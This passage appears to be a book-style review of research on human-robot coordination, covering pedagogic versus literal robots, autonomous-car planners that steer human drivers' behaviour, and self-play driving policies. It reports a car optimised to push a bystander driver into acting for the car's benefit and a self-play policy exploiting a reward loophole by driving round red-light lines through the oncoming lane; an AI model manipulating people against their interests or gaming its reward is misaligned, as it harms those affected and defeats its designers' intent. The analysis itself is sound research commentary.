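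The researchers timed both methods on a cooking task with two ingredients. With three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. When the task had three ingredients, the old method hadn't finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

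Waiting was again a useful signal. In one game, a sandwich needed two pieces of bread and one of meat, and soup needed one piece of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes. The robot began with the meat. In the best solution, the human added a tomato if she wanted soup and waited if she wanted a sandwich, because preparing bread or meat might have confused the robot.

The researchers also varied the human and the robot separately, and found that almost all of the improvement in this task came from the human's teaching. With four recipes and a perfectly rational human who taught, the pragmatic and literal robots both succeeded every time. When she didn't teach, the pragmatic robot succeeded 74 per cent of the time and the literal one 70. (The literal robot is meant to be the best response to a human who doesn't teach, so the difference is probably sampling error.) The only robot that did badly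 with a good teacher was a literal one that assumed she would make mistakes, which succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

### When people don't teach

If teaching matters so much and the robot's expectation of it so little, designers might prefer the literal robot. Milli and Dragan make this case with a proof that covers every game in which the two players share a payoff. Let H₀ be a human who acts alone and R₀ the literal robot, and let H₁ be the pedagogic human and R₁ the pragmatic robot. If U is the payoff that a pair expects, then

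U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot, since otherwise the human would have no reason to teach it. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The human need not be perfectly rational at any stage, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

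In the block game with b = 0.2, the four payoffs are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. The last is low because a person who wants the L and doesn't think about the robot starts at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot takes a side start as a request for a square and spoils her L.

The ranking shows which mistake is worse, but the choice of robot also depends on how many people teach. In the block game, the pragmatic robot earns 0.4 more than the literal one with people who teach and 0.4 less with people who don't, so it is the better choice if more than half of people teach. If b is above one third, the choice makes no difference, because even the literal robot then builds the square when it sees a block at the side.

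Milli and Dragan therefore tested the robots on real behaviour, using coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Some of these people were just doing the task, and others were showing it to a partner. Each robot had to guess the right reward function from eight possibilities. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, which is the situation the pragmatic robot was designed for, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

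One explanation is that people who mean to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

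A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the demonstrations much better than a model of either kind alone, but giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring what they want. A version of their counterexample has nine cooks, three who want soup and six who want salad. One of the soup cooks waits, and so do two of the salad cooks. In an accurate model, a third of each group waits, so a robot that starts out considering soup and salad equally likely stays at 50 per cent when it sees a cook wait. With a wrong model, in which two thirds of salad cooks wait, the robot gives salad a probability of two thirds, which matches the two in three waiting cooks who want it. The wrong model does better here because its error cancels the robot's error of starting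 with equal odds. Such cancellation is a matter of luck, but it means that a designer can't judge a model of people only by how well it predicts their behaviour.

A little evidence favours the pragmatic robot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* includes a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, after hearing which one expected to be taught. The pragmatic robot was clearly better when there were five possible recipes and no different when there were fewer. Its advantage over all the tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one explained that she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If most people choose this way without thinking about which robot they have, it is reasonable for a robot to expect it. But ten of the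 participants had technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two turns.

Lazarski raises a different point in this dispute, calling the pragmatic robot "corrigible by design", which the thesis uses to mean responsive to correction. In the block game, this means that a person working with a pragmatic robot always has a move that gets her the shape she wants. With a literal robot and b = 0.2, a person who wants the square has no such move. This is a modest form of corrigibility, since letting a person choose a shape is much easier than letting her switch the machine off.

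Milli and Dragan's ranking averages over what people actually do, so it doesn't count moves that people could have made but didn't. Those moves matter if people use the same robot long enough to learn them. Someone whose L is spoiled by a pragmatic robot can learn to start with the top block next time, but the square-builder can't learn anything that will help her with the literal robot unless its prior changes. The tile experiment couldn't measure this advantage of the pragmatic robot, because none of its participants worked with a robot and could learn from its mistakes. If each person uses the robot only once, Milli and Dragan's preference for the literal reading is the safer guide unless there is good reason to think that most people teach.

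## The car that reverses at a four-way stop

Two drivers who meet at a junction don't share a payoff, unlike the person and the robot in the office-supply and building-block games. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each would usually rather go first. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner for a car in this position. At a four-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign, the simulated car backed up slightly to get a human driver to go first, though nobody had programmed it to use reversing as a signal.

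Press coverage later included the manoeuvre among examples of robots learning what people prefer. The work is closely related to assistance games, and Anca Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced them. But the car was maximising its own reward, and it used what it knew about the driver to change her behaviour.

Self-driving cars traditionally treat other vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting where they will go and planning to stay out of their way. This makes the cars defensive and hard for other drivers to read, and it can leave them stuck when the gap they need will open only if somebody makes room. To address this, the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues takes into account how other drivers react to the car. If the car edges into a lane, the driver behind will probably brake, so the car can plan on her braking.

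### Predicting how a driver will respond

The planner needs a model of the driver. It assumes that she steers, accelerates and brakes so as to maximise a reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

R_H(x, u_R, u_H) = θ·φ(x, u_R, u_H).

Here x is the current state of both cars, including their positions and speeds. The car's controls over the next few seconds are u_R and the driver's are u_H. The list φ contains the features and θ contains their weights. Researchers choose the features by hand, as *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) explains. The features can include the distances to lane boundaries, road edges and other cars.

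The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning. In a companion study, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), the same four researchers describe fitting them to demonstrations they collected in a driving simulator. The other cars in these demonstrations were automated and followed fixed routes, so the reward used for driving among responsive cars was learned from demonstrations that had none.

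With this model, the car solves one optimisation problem inside another:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

The inner problem, on the first line, is to predict what the driver would do if the car adopted a given plan. The outer problem is to choose the plan that is best for the car, given how she would respond to it. R_R is the car's own reward, which the designers write.

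The inner problem assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance and treats it as fixed. Researchers call this a leader–follower model, because one player commits to a plan and the other responds to it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the car and the driver as playing a two-player game of this kind. Without the assumption, the problem would be circular, since what she should do depends on what the car will do, which depends in turn on what she will do. The block game analysis avoided this circularity by starting with a person who ignores the robot.

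Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the car can't try every plan. Instead, it calculates how a small change in its plan would change her best response. At her best response, the slope of her reward is zero, and it has to stay zero when the plan changes. With one control each, this gives

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R) / (∂²R_H/∂u_H²).

Suppose she is approaching a junction at speed v, in metres per second, and the nose of the car sticks out p metres into her path. Let her reward be −(v − 10)² − 4pv, so she likes to travel at 10 metres per second but dislikes passing a protruding car at speed. Her best speed is 10 − 2p, so every metre the car creeps forward slows her by 2 metres per second. The formula gives the same answer, −(−4)/(−2) = −2. The car can therefore partly control her speed by choosing its own position.

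The car optimises over a short period, carries out only the first step, looks at what the driver did and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. It lets the car correct itself when she doesn't brake as expected. It also doesn't quite fit the leader–follower model, in which she responds to a complete plan, because the car may abandon that plan a moment later.

### Merging, blocking and backing up

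The planner produced several manoeuvres that human drivers would recognise. On a multi-lane road, a car that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle planned conservatively and merged behind her. A car that predicted her response merged ahead, predicting that she would brake. In another simulation, the car blocked two lanes to get her to move to a third. At the four-way stop, it reversed, predicting that she would drive on. Sadigh and colleagues stress that these behaviours came from the optimisation, "without ever explicitly modeling communication".

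They also ran a user study in which people drove the other car in the simulator, and they conclude only that the results "suggest" the car can bring about the changes it plans for. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a journal article that combines and extends the two 2016 papers, reports that a car using the driver model was also more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

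In this model, the driver goes because the car has moved away and crossing is now safer. Reversing is not strictly a message, since she already knows the car's plan. In the office-supply game, by contrast, making one paperclip and one staple helped because it changed what the robot believed.

A real driver doesn't know the plan and will probably read some intention into the movement. Reversing will work better than the model predicts if she takes it as an invitation, but it may work worse if she thinks the car is about to park.

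### What the car was rewarded for

The car reverses only if reversing scores well under R_R. Suppose that an automated car and a human driver have both stopped at the junction. Crossing is worth 3 to the driver, minus a risk penalty of 5 if the automated car creeps forward, 4 if it stays where it is and 1 if it backs up. Waiting is worth 0, so she crosses only if the car backs up. For the car, crossing first is worth 4, crossing second is worth 2 and a stand-off is worth 0. Backing up subtracts 0.5. The last column adds a bonus of 3 to the car's reward if she goes first.

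| The car's plan | Her best response | Car's reward | Car's reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep forward | Wait | 4 | 4 |
| Stay | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Back up | Cross | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A car rewarded only for its own progress and safety creeps forward, because it predicts that the driver will wait. With the bonus, it backs up, even though its model of the driver is the same.

According to the published descriptions, the reversing car belongs in the last column. The abstract of the 2018 article reports the gain in efficiency and says the robot can also "target specific desired effects", such as getting a person to switch lanes or to proceed first through an intersection. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues labels some of the simulations "Make Someone Slow Down", "Make Someone Speed Up" and "Make Someone Change Lane". The researchers therefore specified the effect they wanted but not the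 manoeuvre, and the optimiser found that backing up would produce that effect.

Watching the car would not reveal this. If the rules of the road did not allow the car in the table to creep forward, it would back up even without the bonus, since 1.5 is better than 0. Merging ahead is ambiguous in the same way. According to the 2016 abstract, the car merges in front of a person "to get them to slow down or to reach its own goal faster". The person's braking is the aim in the first case and a side effect in the second, but the merge looks the same to them.

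### Inching forward to see who is driving

So far we have assumed that the car is certain about the driver's reward. Sadigh and colleagues drop this assumption in the companion study, where the car doesn't know whether the driver is paying attention and can act to find out.

The researchers represent the two kinds of driver with two sets of weights. An attentive driver has the weights learned by IRL. For a distracted driver, they reduce the weights on avoiding collisions by hand. The car starts with a belief about which kind of driver it faces and updates that belief with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the driver is noisily rational.

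In the earlier example, the attentive driver's reward was −(v − 10)² − 4pv. Let the distracted driver's be −(v − 10)² − 0.5pv, which makes her best speed 10 − 0.25p. If the car stays behind the line, p is 0 and the best speed for both drivers is 10 metres per second, so the driver's speed gives the car no information about which type she is. If the car inches forward by one metre, the attentive driver's best speed drops to 8 and the distracted driver's only to 9.75. If drivers choose each speed with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, an attentive driver is exp(1.75²) ≈ 21 times as likely as a distracted one to slow to 8. When the car observes that speed, its probability that she is paying attention rises from, say, 50 per cent to about 96 per cent.

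To make the car look for such opportunities, the researchers reward it for becoming less uncertain. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ), which is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when the car is sure. With logarithms to base 2, the observation above reduces the entropy from 1 to about 0.26. At each step the car receives

r = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + κ r_goal,

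where b_t is its belief at time t, r_goal is its ordinary driving reward and κ is a weight that the researchers chose by experiment. The second term is partly a safety measure, since a car rewarded only for information would have no reason to avoid hitting the person it was studying.

The researchers compared this active car with a passive one, which updated its belief in the same way but chose its actions only to avoid collisions. On a highway, the active car nudged into the lane of the driver beside it or braked in front of the driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward while the passive car stayed where it was. With simulated drivers, the active car reached a more accurate belief in all three situations. The passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, or the reverse.

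Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met both cars, sometimes while watching the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. Across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for people watching the road and 0.34 for people on the phone. The active car was better than the passive car at recognising both kinds of driver, giving attentive drivers a higher probability and distracted drivers a lower one.

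These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the analysis used the car's belief over the course of each drive, so it contains many related readings from the same eight young adults. The result is good evidence that the method worked on these people in these three situations, and much weaker evidence about how often it would misjudge a stranger on a real road.

The active car also adjusted its behaviour as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane after nudging into hers, and it braked less sharply in front of her. At the intersection it stopped inching forward and backed up to make space. This second reversal has a different cause from the first. Here the car was rewarded both for learning about the driver and for driving safely, and backing away from someone who isn't looking is a good way to drive safely.

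The car inches forward to draw out information it lacks from the driver, who doesn't have to know that she is revealing anything. In the office-supply game, by contrast, the person who had the information chose an action that would reveal it.

### Influencing a driver and assisting her

The differences from an assistance game are easier to see side by side:

| | Assistance game | Car that reverses to let her go first | Car that probes |
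|---|---|---|---|
| Reward that the machine maximises | The human's | Its own, with a target for her behaviour | Its own, plus a reward for information |
| What it doesn't know about her | What she wants | Nothing, because it assumes her reward is known | Whether she is attentive |
| Who commits first | Varies | The car | The car |
| How it uses its model of her | To serve her | To change what she does | To predict her better |

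The two designs differ in the top row, which is whether the car's objective includes the person's reward. If it doesn't, knowing more about her reward only helps the car predict her. The order of moves matters least. In the cooking model of Fisac and colleagues, the person sees the robot's action before she chooses her own, and that is still an assistance game.

The designs behave differently if she isn't ready to cross. Suppose she has stopped at the junction to read a map. An assisting car would treat her hesitation as evidence about her preferences and stop trying to send her across. The car with the bonus has a fixed estimate of her reward. It would still earn 3 for getting her to go first, so if she doesn't move, it may back up further to make crossing more attractive.

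Her response also doesn't prove that she benefits. In the leader–follower model, she always does what is best for her *given the car's plan*. When the car creeps forward, her best option is to wait, which is worth 0. Without the car, she could have crossed without risk for 3. Even when it backs up for her, she gets only 2. In the terms used earlier, the car's passengers are its principals and she is a bystander, so a proof that the car benefits them would not cover her. Designers can change the car's objective, as *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) does by adding a term for the inconvenience the car causes other drivers.

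The model of the distracted driver shows how much a model's purpose matters. It describes a driver on her phone as caring less about collisions, when she just hasn't seen the car. The error may be harmless for prediction, because both kinds of driver fail to brake. But if an assisting car took the lower weight on collisions as a fact about her preferences, it would conclude that she didn't much mind being hit. This is the same mistake as thinking that Russell's losing chess player wanted to lose.

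A popular account, published in Quanta Magazine in 2020, blurs the distinction. It sets out Russell's three principles, then describes robots that learn preferences people have never put into words. It also mentions robots that invent behaviours to "help resolve human ambiguity", such as self-driving cars that "developed the habit of backing up a bit" at four-way stops to tell human drivers to go ahead.

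The car did use a reward learned from human driving, and nobody coded the manoeuvre. But it had learned that reward beforehand, and it learned nothing new about what the driver wanted by backing up. If backing up reduced anyone's uncertainty, it was the driver's uncertainty about the car. The "habit" was also the output of a planner in a simulator, which recalculated its next move at every step. Inching forward would have been a better example because it does resolve uncertainty about a person, though about her attention rather than her preferences.

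### More realistic drivers

Both 2016 papers study one automated car and one human driver at a time. This is a severe restriction for a method about influence, because a driver who brakes for the car also affects whoever is behind her. The assumption that the driver knows the car's plan is also hard to defend, because real drivers have to guess it.

Sadigh and colleagues list further problems. The planner needs a separate reward function for every kind of driver, which may be hard to obtain or inaccurate. It ran close to real time but was still too slow. It also assumes that the driver's style stays the same throughout the encounter, but probing might change it, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive if the car keeps testing them. The researchers had not tested whether people would accept being probed.

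Experienced drivers could cause a different problem. The active car gave way to people who seemed distracted, so a driver who noticed this could pretend not to look and get through the junction first. She would gain nothing by misleading the robot in an assistance game, because it is trying to get her what she wants. But a car on the road has its own passengers to serve, so she could benefit from misleading it.

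The 2018 article addresses some of these limits. It sets out the general problem as a game and states which assumptions make it solvable. It also tests how the car's behaviour adapts to different starting positions, and extends probing from driving style to what the driver intends to do. The 2016 work left open whether better knowledge of the driver helps the car. The 2018 article reports that active probing improved efficiency as well as the car's estimates.

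In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) combined a mobile robot's movements with explicit visual, audible or tactile signals. Such signals could help because people may misread a movement such as backing up. The robot still predicts what people will do using a reward function learned through IRL.

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) assumes that the human driver plans for both cars and maximises a reward that includes the goals of both. This resembles the common payoff of an assistance game, but only in the autonomous car's model of her. The designers choose the joint reward, and if she doesn't care whether the autonomous car reaches its lane, it may plan to use a gap that she never opens.

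All these planners depend on accurate driver models. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) proposes a procedure for validating such models and applies it to a replica of the IRL model from one of the first such planners. The paper notes that the weights differ from person to person. A car that uses one generic driver model therefore predicts an average across people who may respond quite differently from one another when it pulls out in front of them.

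*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) applies the leader–follower model to an intersection where an automated car heading east meets a human driver heading north. Whoever reaches the crossing line first has the right of way, and both try to get through as fast as they safely can. The car plans five seconds ahead and tries to persuade the human to yield. Its reward accounts for progress towards its goal, the effort of steering and accelerating, and collisions.

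Because the car can't be certain how the driver will respond, the planner also has a *chance constraint*, which keeps the predicted probability of violating the safety limits at or below 2 per cent over the planning period. That prediction is only as reliable as the car's model of the human. When no plan meets the constraint, the planner uses the reward to choose the least bad option.

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers some evidence about what drivers think of such encounters. It compared three models for controlling a car. One had learned from human driving and responded to what the other driver did, while the other two were set either always to yield or never to yield. The responsive behaviour was associated with less stress and more decisive interactions, and the paper recommends that automated cars adopt socially familiar patterns of driving.

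That result counts against solving the problem by making cars always yield. Once people know that rule, they can be sure who has priority, yet the results favour a car whose behaviour depends on theirs. It is unclear whether drivers liked that car because it responded to them or because its driving was familiar, since it was also the only car that had learned from human driving.

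## Driving conventions learned in simulation and tested on people

Planners like the one Sadigh and colleagues built need a model of the other driver, but self-play trains a car without one. Many copies of one driving policy share simulated roads and learn by trial and error from their encounters with each other, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and chess. In driving, the copies develop ways to settle who goes first, but the method does not ensure that these match the ones people use.

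### A billion kilometres among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, applied this idea at a far larger scale than earlier experiments. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

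Agents earned reward for reaching their destinations, avoiding collisions and driving straight along the middle of their lane. They lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating or jerking too hard. The researchers scripted no traffic situations and used no recordings of human driving. They varied the weights on the reward terms at random from one agent to the next, so some drivers were cautious, some tended to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent had access only to its own weights, so it had to learn to cope with other drivers whose style it couldn't observe.

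Several kinds of coordination appeared that no reward term asked for. Cars took turns where lanes merged, got through busy roundabouts and junctions without signals, and cleared occasional gridlocks. These skills took a long time to develop. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of experience the cars left their lanes and crashed. They began to merge across lanes after 5 billion steps, though cars in the far lane usually failed, and all of them got through reliably after 100 billion. (Stopping at red lights and keeping to a lane don't count as emergent in this sense, because the reward paid for them directly.)

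The finished policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and its own fault. When the policy drove every car and was set to drive safely, an incident occurred about once every 3 million kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But those Americans were driving on real roads among other people, while the simulated cars met only cautious copies of themselves.

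The benchmarks didn't include live people either. Hand-written rules control the traffic in CARLA. The cars in nuPlan and Waymax use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap from the one ahead. In Waymax they also follow paths recorded from human drivers, but the formula doesn't account for whether another driver intends to yield. The results are strong evidence that the policy can get through unfamiliar traffic without hitting things, but weak evidence about whether a person at a junction would understand it.

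### Two rules for one junction

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction together, one from the left and one from the right. Each can go or wait, with these payoffs:

| | The other car goes | The other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −20 (crash) | 4 |
| Wait | 3 | 0 (stand-off) |

"Right goes first" and "left goes first" are equally good rules. Under either, one car gets 4 and the other gets 3.

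If the other car goes with probability g, going is worth 4(1 − g) − 20g and waiting is worth 3g, so going is better only when g is below 4/27, or about 15 per cent. Copies that start by acting at random crash often, so they all learn to go less often. Eventually, by chance, cars from one side, say the left, fall below 15 per cent first. Cars from the right then do better by going, which gives cars from the left even more reason to wait. Soon every copy follows "right goes first" and the crashes stop. If cars from the right had fallen below 15 per cent first, the copies would have settled on the opposite rule.

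If one copy is replaced with a person who learned "left goes first", both go and crash when the robot comes from the right, and both wait when it comes from the left. Each would drive well among drivers who follow the same rule as it does. Coming from the right, the robot should go only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the person will wait. In self-play the other car always waited, so the robot had no reason to learn any doubt. Gigaflow's random weights help with part of this problem because they produce other drivers that put less weight on avoiding crashes or obeying red lights, but they don't directly vary the rule for who goes first.

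Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found something very similar in practice. They trained policies in the style of Gigaflow on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. None collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The copies had a reliable way of settling priority, but it depended almost not at all on the stop line, which is what human drivers use.

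When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the same policy stopped in 14 per cent of cases and passed behind them in 71 per cent. Passing behind avoids a collision if the pedestrian keeps walking, but a real pedestrian who sees that the car isn't stopping may well freeze or step back.

Some of this comes from the reward, which had no term for giving way at stop lines. The reward also had a loophole much like the one in the vacuum-cleaner example: it penalised running a red light only if the car crossed the line in its own lane, so the policy sometimes drove round the line through the oncoming lane. Gigaflow's policy may not have the same faults, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of its size, were trained on at most 630 years of experience, and did far worse on the benchmarks. On CARLA's standard test routes, the better-scoring Tartu network averaged 30 out of 100, against 93 for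 Gigaflow.

However, more training may not solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies for up to 100 billion steps, then tested them among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Extra training alone did not close the performance gap between the two settings, whether the reward was simple or more detailed. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied rewards as an effective remedy, which fits the idea that a policy needs exposure to different partners as well as more driving.

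### The cooking game

The classic evidence on this problem comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study why self-play works so well in Go yet fails in a team. In the game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for a shared reward of 20. The paper's explanation is that a program can safely expect perfect play from an opponent, whose mistakes can only help it, but a partner's unexpected move can ruin a plan that relied on the partner playing perfectly.

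The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small population of other agents, and agents trained with a crude model of a human partner, which predicted a person's next action. They had about 16 recorded human games per kitchen and used half to train this model and half to build a separate simulated human for testing. The self-play and population-trained agents did much worse with the simulated human than with themselves, and the agent trained with the human model did much better with it than either.

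Sixty people recruited online then each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

One kitchen had a ring-shaped corridor, so, like the junction, it allowed two possible rules. For each part of the task, the self-play agents usually expected traffic to move in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference. When an agent bumped into a person, it kept doing so until the person gave way.

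That also suggests why the advantage shrank with real people. In another kitchen, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving hatch even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way, which the simulated human couldn't do. A team score therefore overstates how well an inflexible agent cooperates, because the person has done the adapting.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, since population training should have had the same benefit and didn't. But that population may not have been varied enough. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. Only the agent trained on a deliberately diverse set of conventions beat the average score with an expert human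 partner (p = 0.045), so the right kind of variety seems to help too, not just human data.

### Half an hour of human driving

For cars, researchers have tried to get the best of both by letting a policy learn through self-play while penalising it for straying from human habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained the real policy π by self-play to maximise, in its basic form,

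expected sum of [r(o, a) − λ · KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o))],

where r is the reward for taking action a after observing o. The second term uses the KL divergence between the two policies' choices, and λ (here a weight on the penalty, not a measure of rationality) can be small.

The junction shows why a small penalty may be enough. Suppose that people coming from the right go 90 per cent of the time. A policy that follows "right goes first" and goes 98 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.08 from them. One that follows "left goes first" and goes 2 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 3.2. With λ = 0.06, one of the values that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used, the penalties are 0.005 and 0.19. Both are small compared with the −20 for a crash, but the two rules earn the same reward, so even a small difference in penalty can break the tie in favour of the human rule.

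The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, with copies in all the cars or with one controlled car among replayed recordings of real drivers:

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed drivers | Reached its goal among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play kept close to human data | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
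| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

The policy trained by pure self-play collided with recorded human drivers three times as often as with copies of itself. Adding the penalty nearly halved its collisions with the recorded drivers. A policy trained only by imitation collided with them about as rarely as the penalized one, but it reached its goal less than half the time.

These are still terrible drivers, but a successor with far more training did much better. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving, with a reward of just +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Among replayed drivers, pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7 per cent, with no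 clear further gain from using up to 30 hours. An imitation system trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. With the human data, the share of policy-caused collisions above 15 miles per hour also fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The cars kept a greater distance, cut in less and gave way more at intersections, though they left the road slightly more often.

Not all of the progress came from human data. Between the two studies, the total collision rate for pure self-play among replayed drivers fell from 27.3 to 2.7 per cent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the simulators and the choice of controlled car differed, but training on a much larger scale probably explains much of the drop. *SPACeR* (2025) goes further towards using human data, taking a human-like reward signal from a large model of driving. It still names divergence from human behaviour as one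 of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

A replayed driver also can't react as a person would, by braking, waving the car through or changing her mind, and she may drive into the back of a car that stops where the original one didn't. Replay therefore tests whether a car fits in with what people did in the recording, but not whether it can coordinate with people who respond to it. Both studies by Cornelisse also took their demonstrations from the self-driving vehicles that recorded the scenes, because the data on those vehicles were the most accurate, so how human the learned habits are depends on whether a person or the software was driving.

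### When the car swerves for you

Machines can also change the conventions that people have with each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, recruited 300 people online to play ten rounds of a driving game in pairs. Each person remotely drove a small robotic car, watching through its camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Drivers earned a larger bonus the sooner they arrived, up to $1.50 a round. Leaving the road to let the other car past cut a driver's speed by 75 per cent.

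This is a game of chicken. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run and loses 4 for swerving. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. If they take turns giving way, each alternates between 10 and 6, averaging 8. Now add automatic steering that swerves both cars at the last moment and takes 3 points from each driver. Going straight then gives a driver 10 if the other swerves and 7 if she doesn't, while swerving gives 6 either way. So both go straight every time and get 7, although taking turns would have given them an average of 8.

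In the main experiment, 120 pairs had no assistance, automatic braking, automatic steering, or both. Braking stopped the car once, at a fixed distance from an obstacle, and left the driver to decide what to do next. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The results, as shares of all rounds, were:

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Pair took turns, no messages | Pair took turns, with messages |
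|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Braking made people more willing to give way, apparently because it gave them time to see what the other driver was doing. By itself, it did not significantly increase turn-taking or reduce crashes. Being able to communicate had a much larger effect on turn-taking, except when the cars could steer themselves. Drivers with automatic steering approached faster and hadn't swerved by the time the warning sounded in 96 to 97 per cent of cases. They sent a message only 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for drivers without assistance, and often passed each other before the message could arrive.

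With both systems, an automatic swerve reduced the driver's payoff more than a manual one, because the car first stopped and then slowed down. Taking turns should therefore have been worthwhile again, yet people rarely did it, which suggests that payoffs weren't the whole explanation. Shirado and colleagues propose that people had also stopped thinking of the road as a problem they shared.

Automatic steering did reduce crashes, and drivers who had it earned more than anyone else, including the pairs who took turns. Among drivers who could send messages, those with automatic steering averaged 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without it. The researchers describe the difference as a surcharge that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to be reciprocal, though nobody had chosen to pay it. But people were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of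 how much they had earned.

The remaining 30 pairs switched halfway through. In 15 of them, automatic steering came on after the fifth round, and the rate of giving way dropped quickly. In the other 15, it went off, and the rate did not recover significantly in the remaining five rounds (p = 0.826). With so few pairs and rounds, this can't rule out a slow or modest recovery. But the contrast in speed is striking, because the second group was now playing exactly the game in which other pairs had given way at least a third of the time.

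### The human model an assistance game needs

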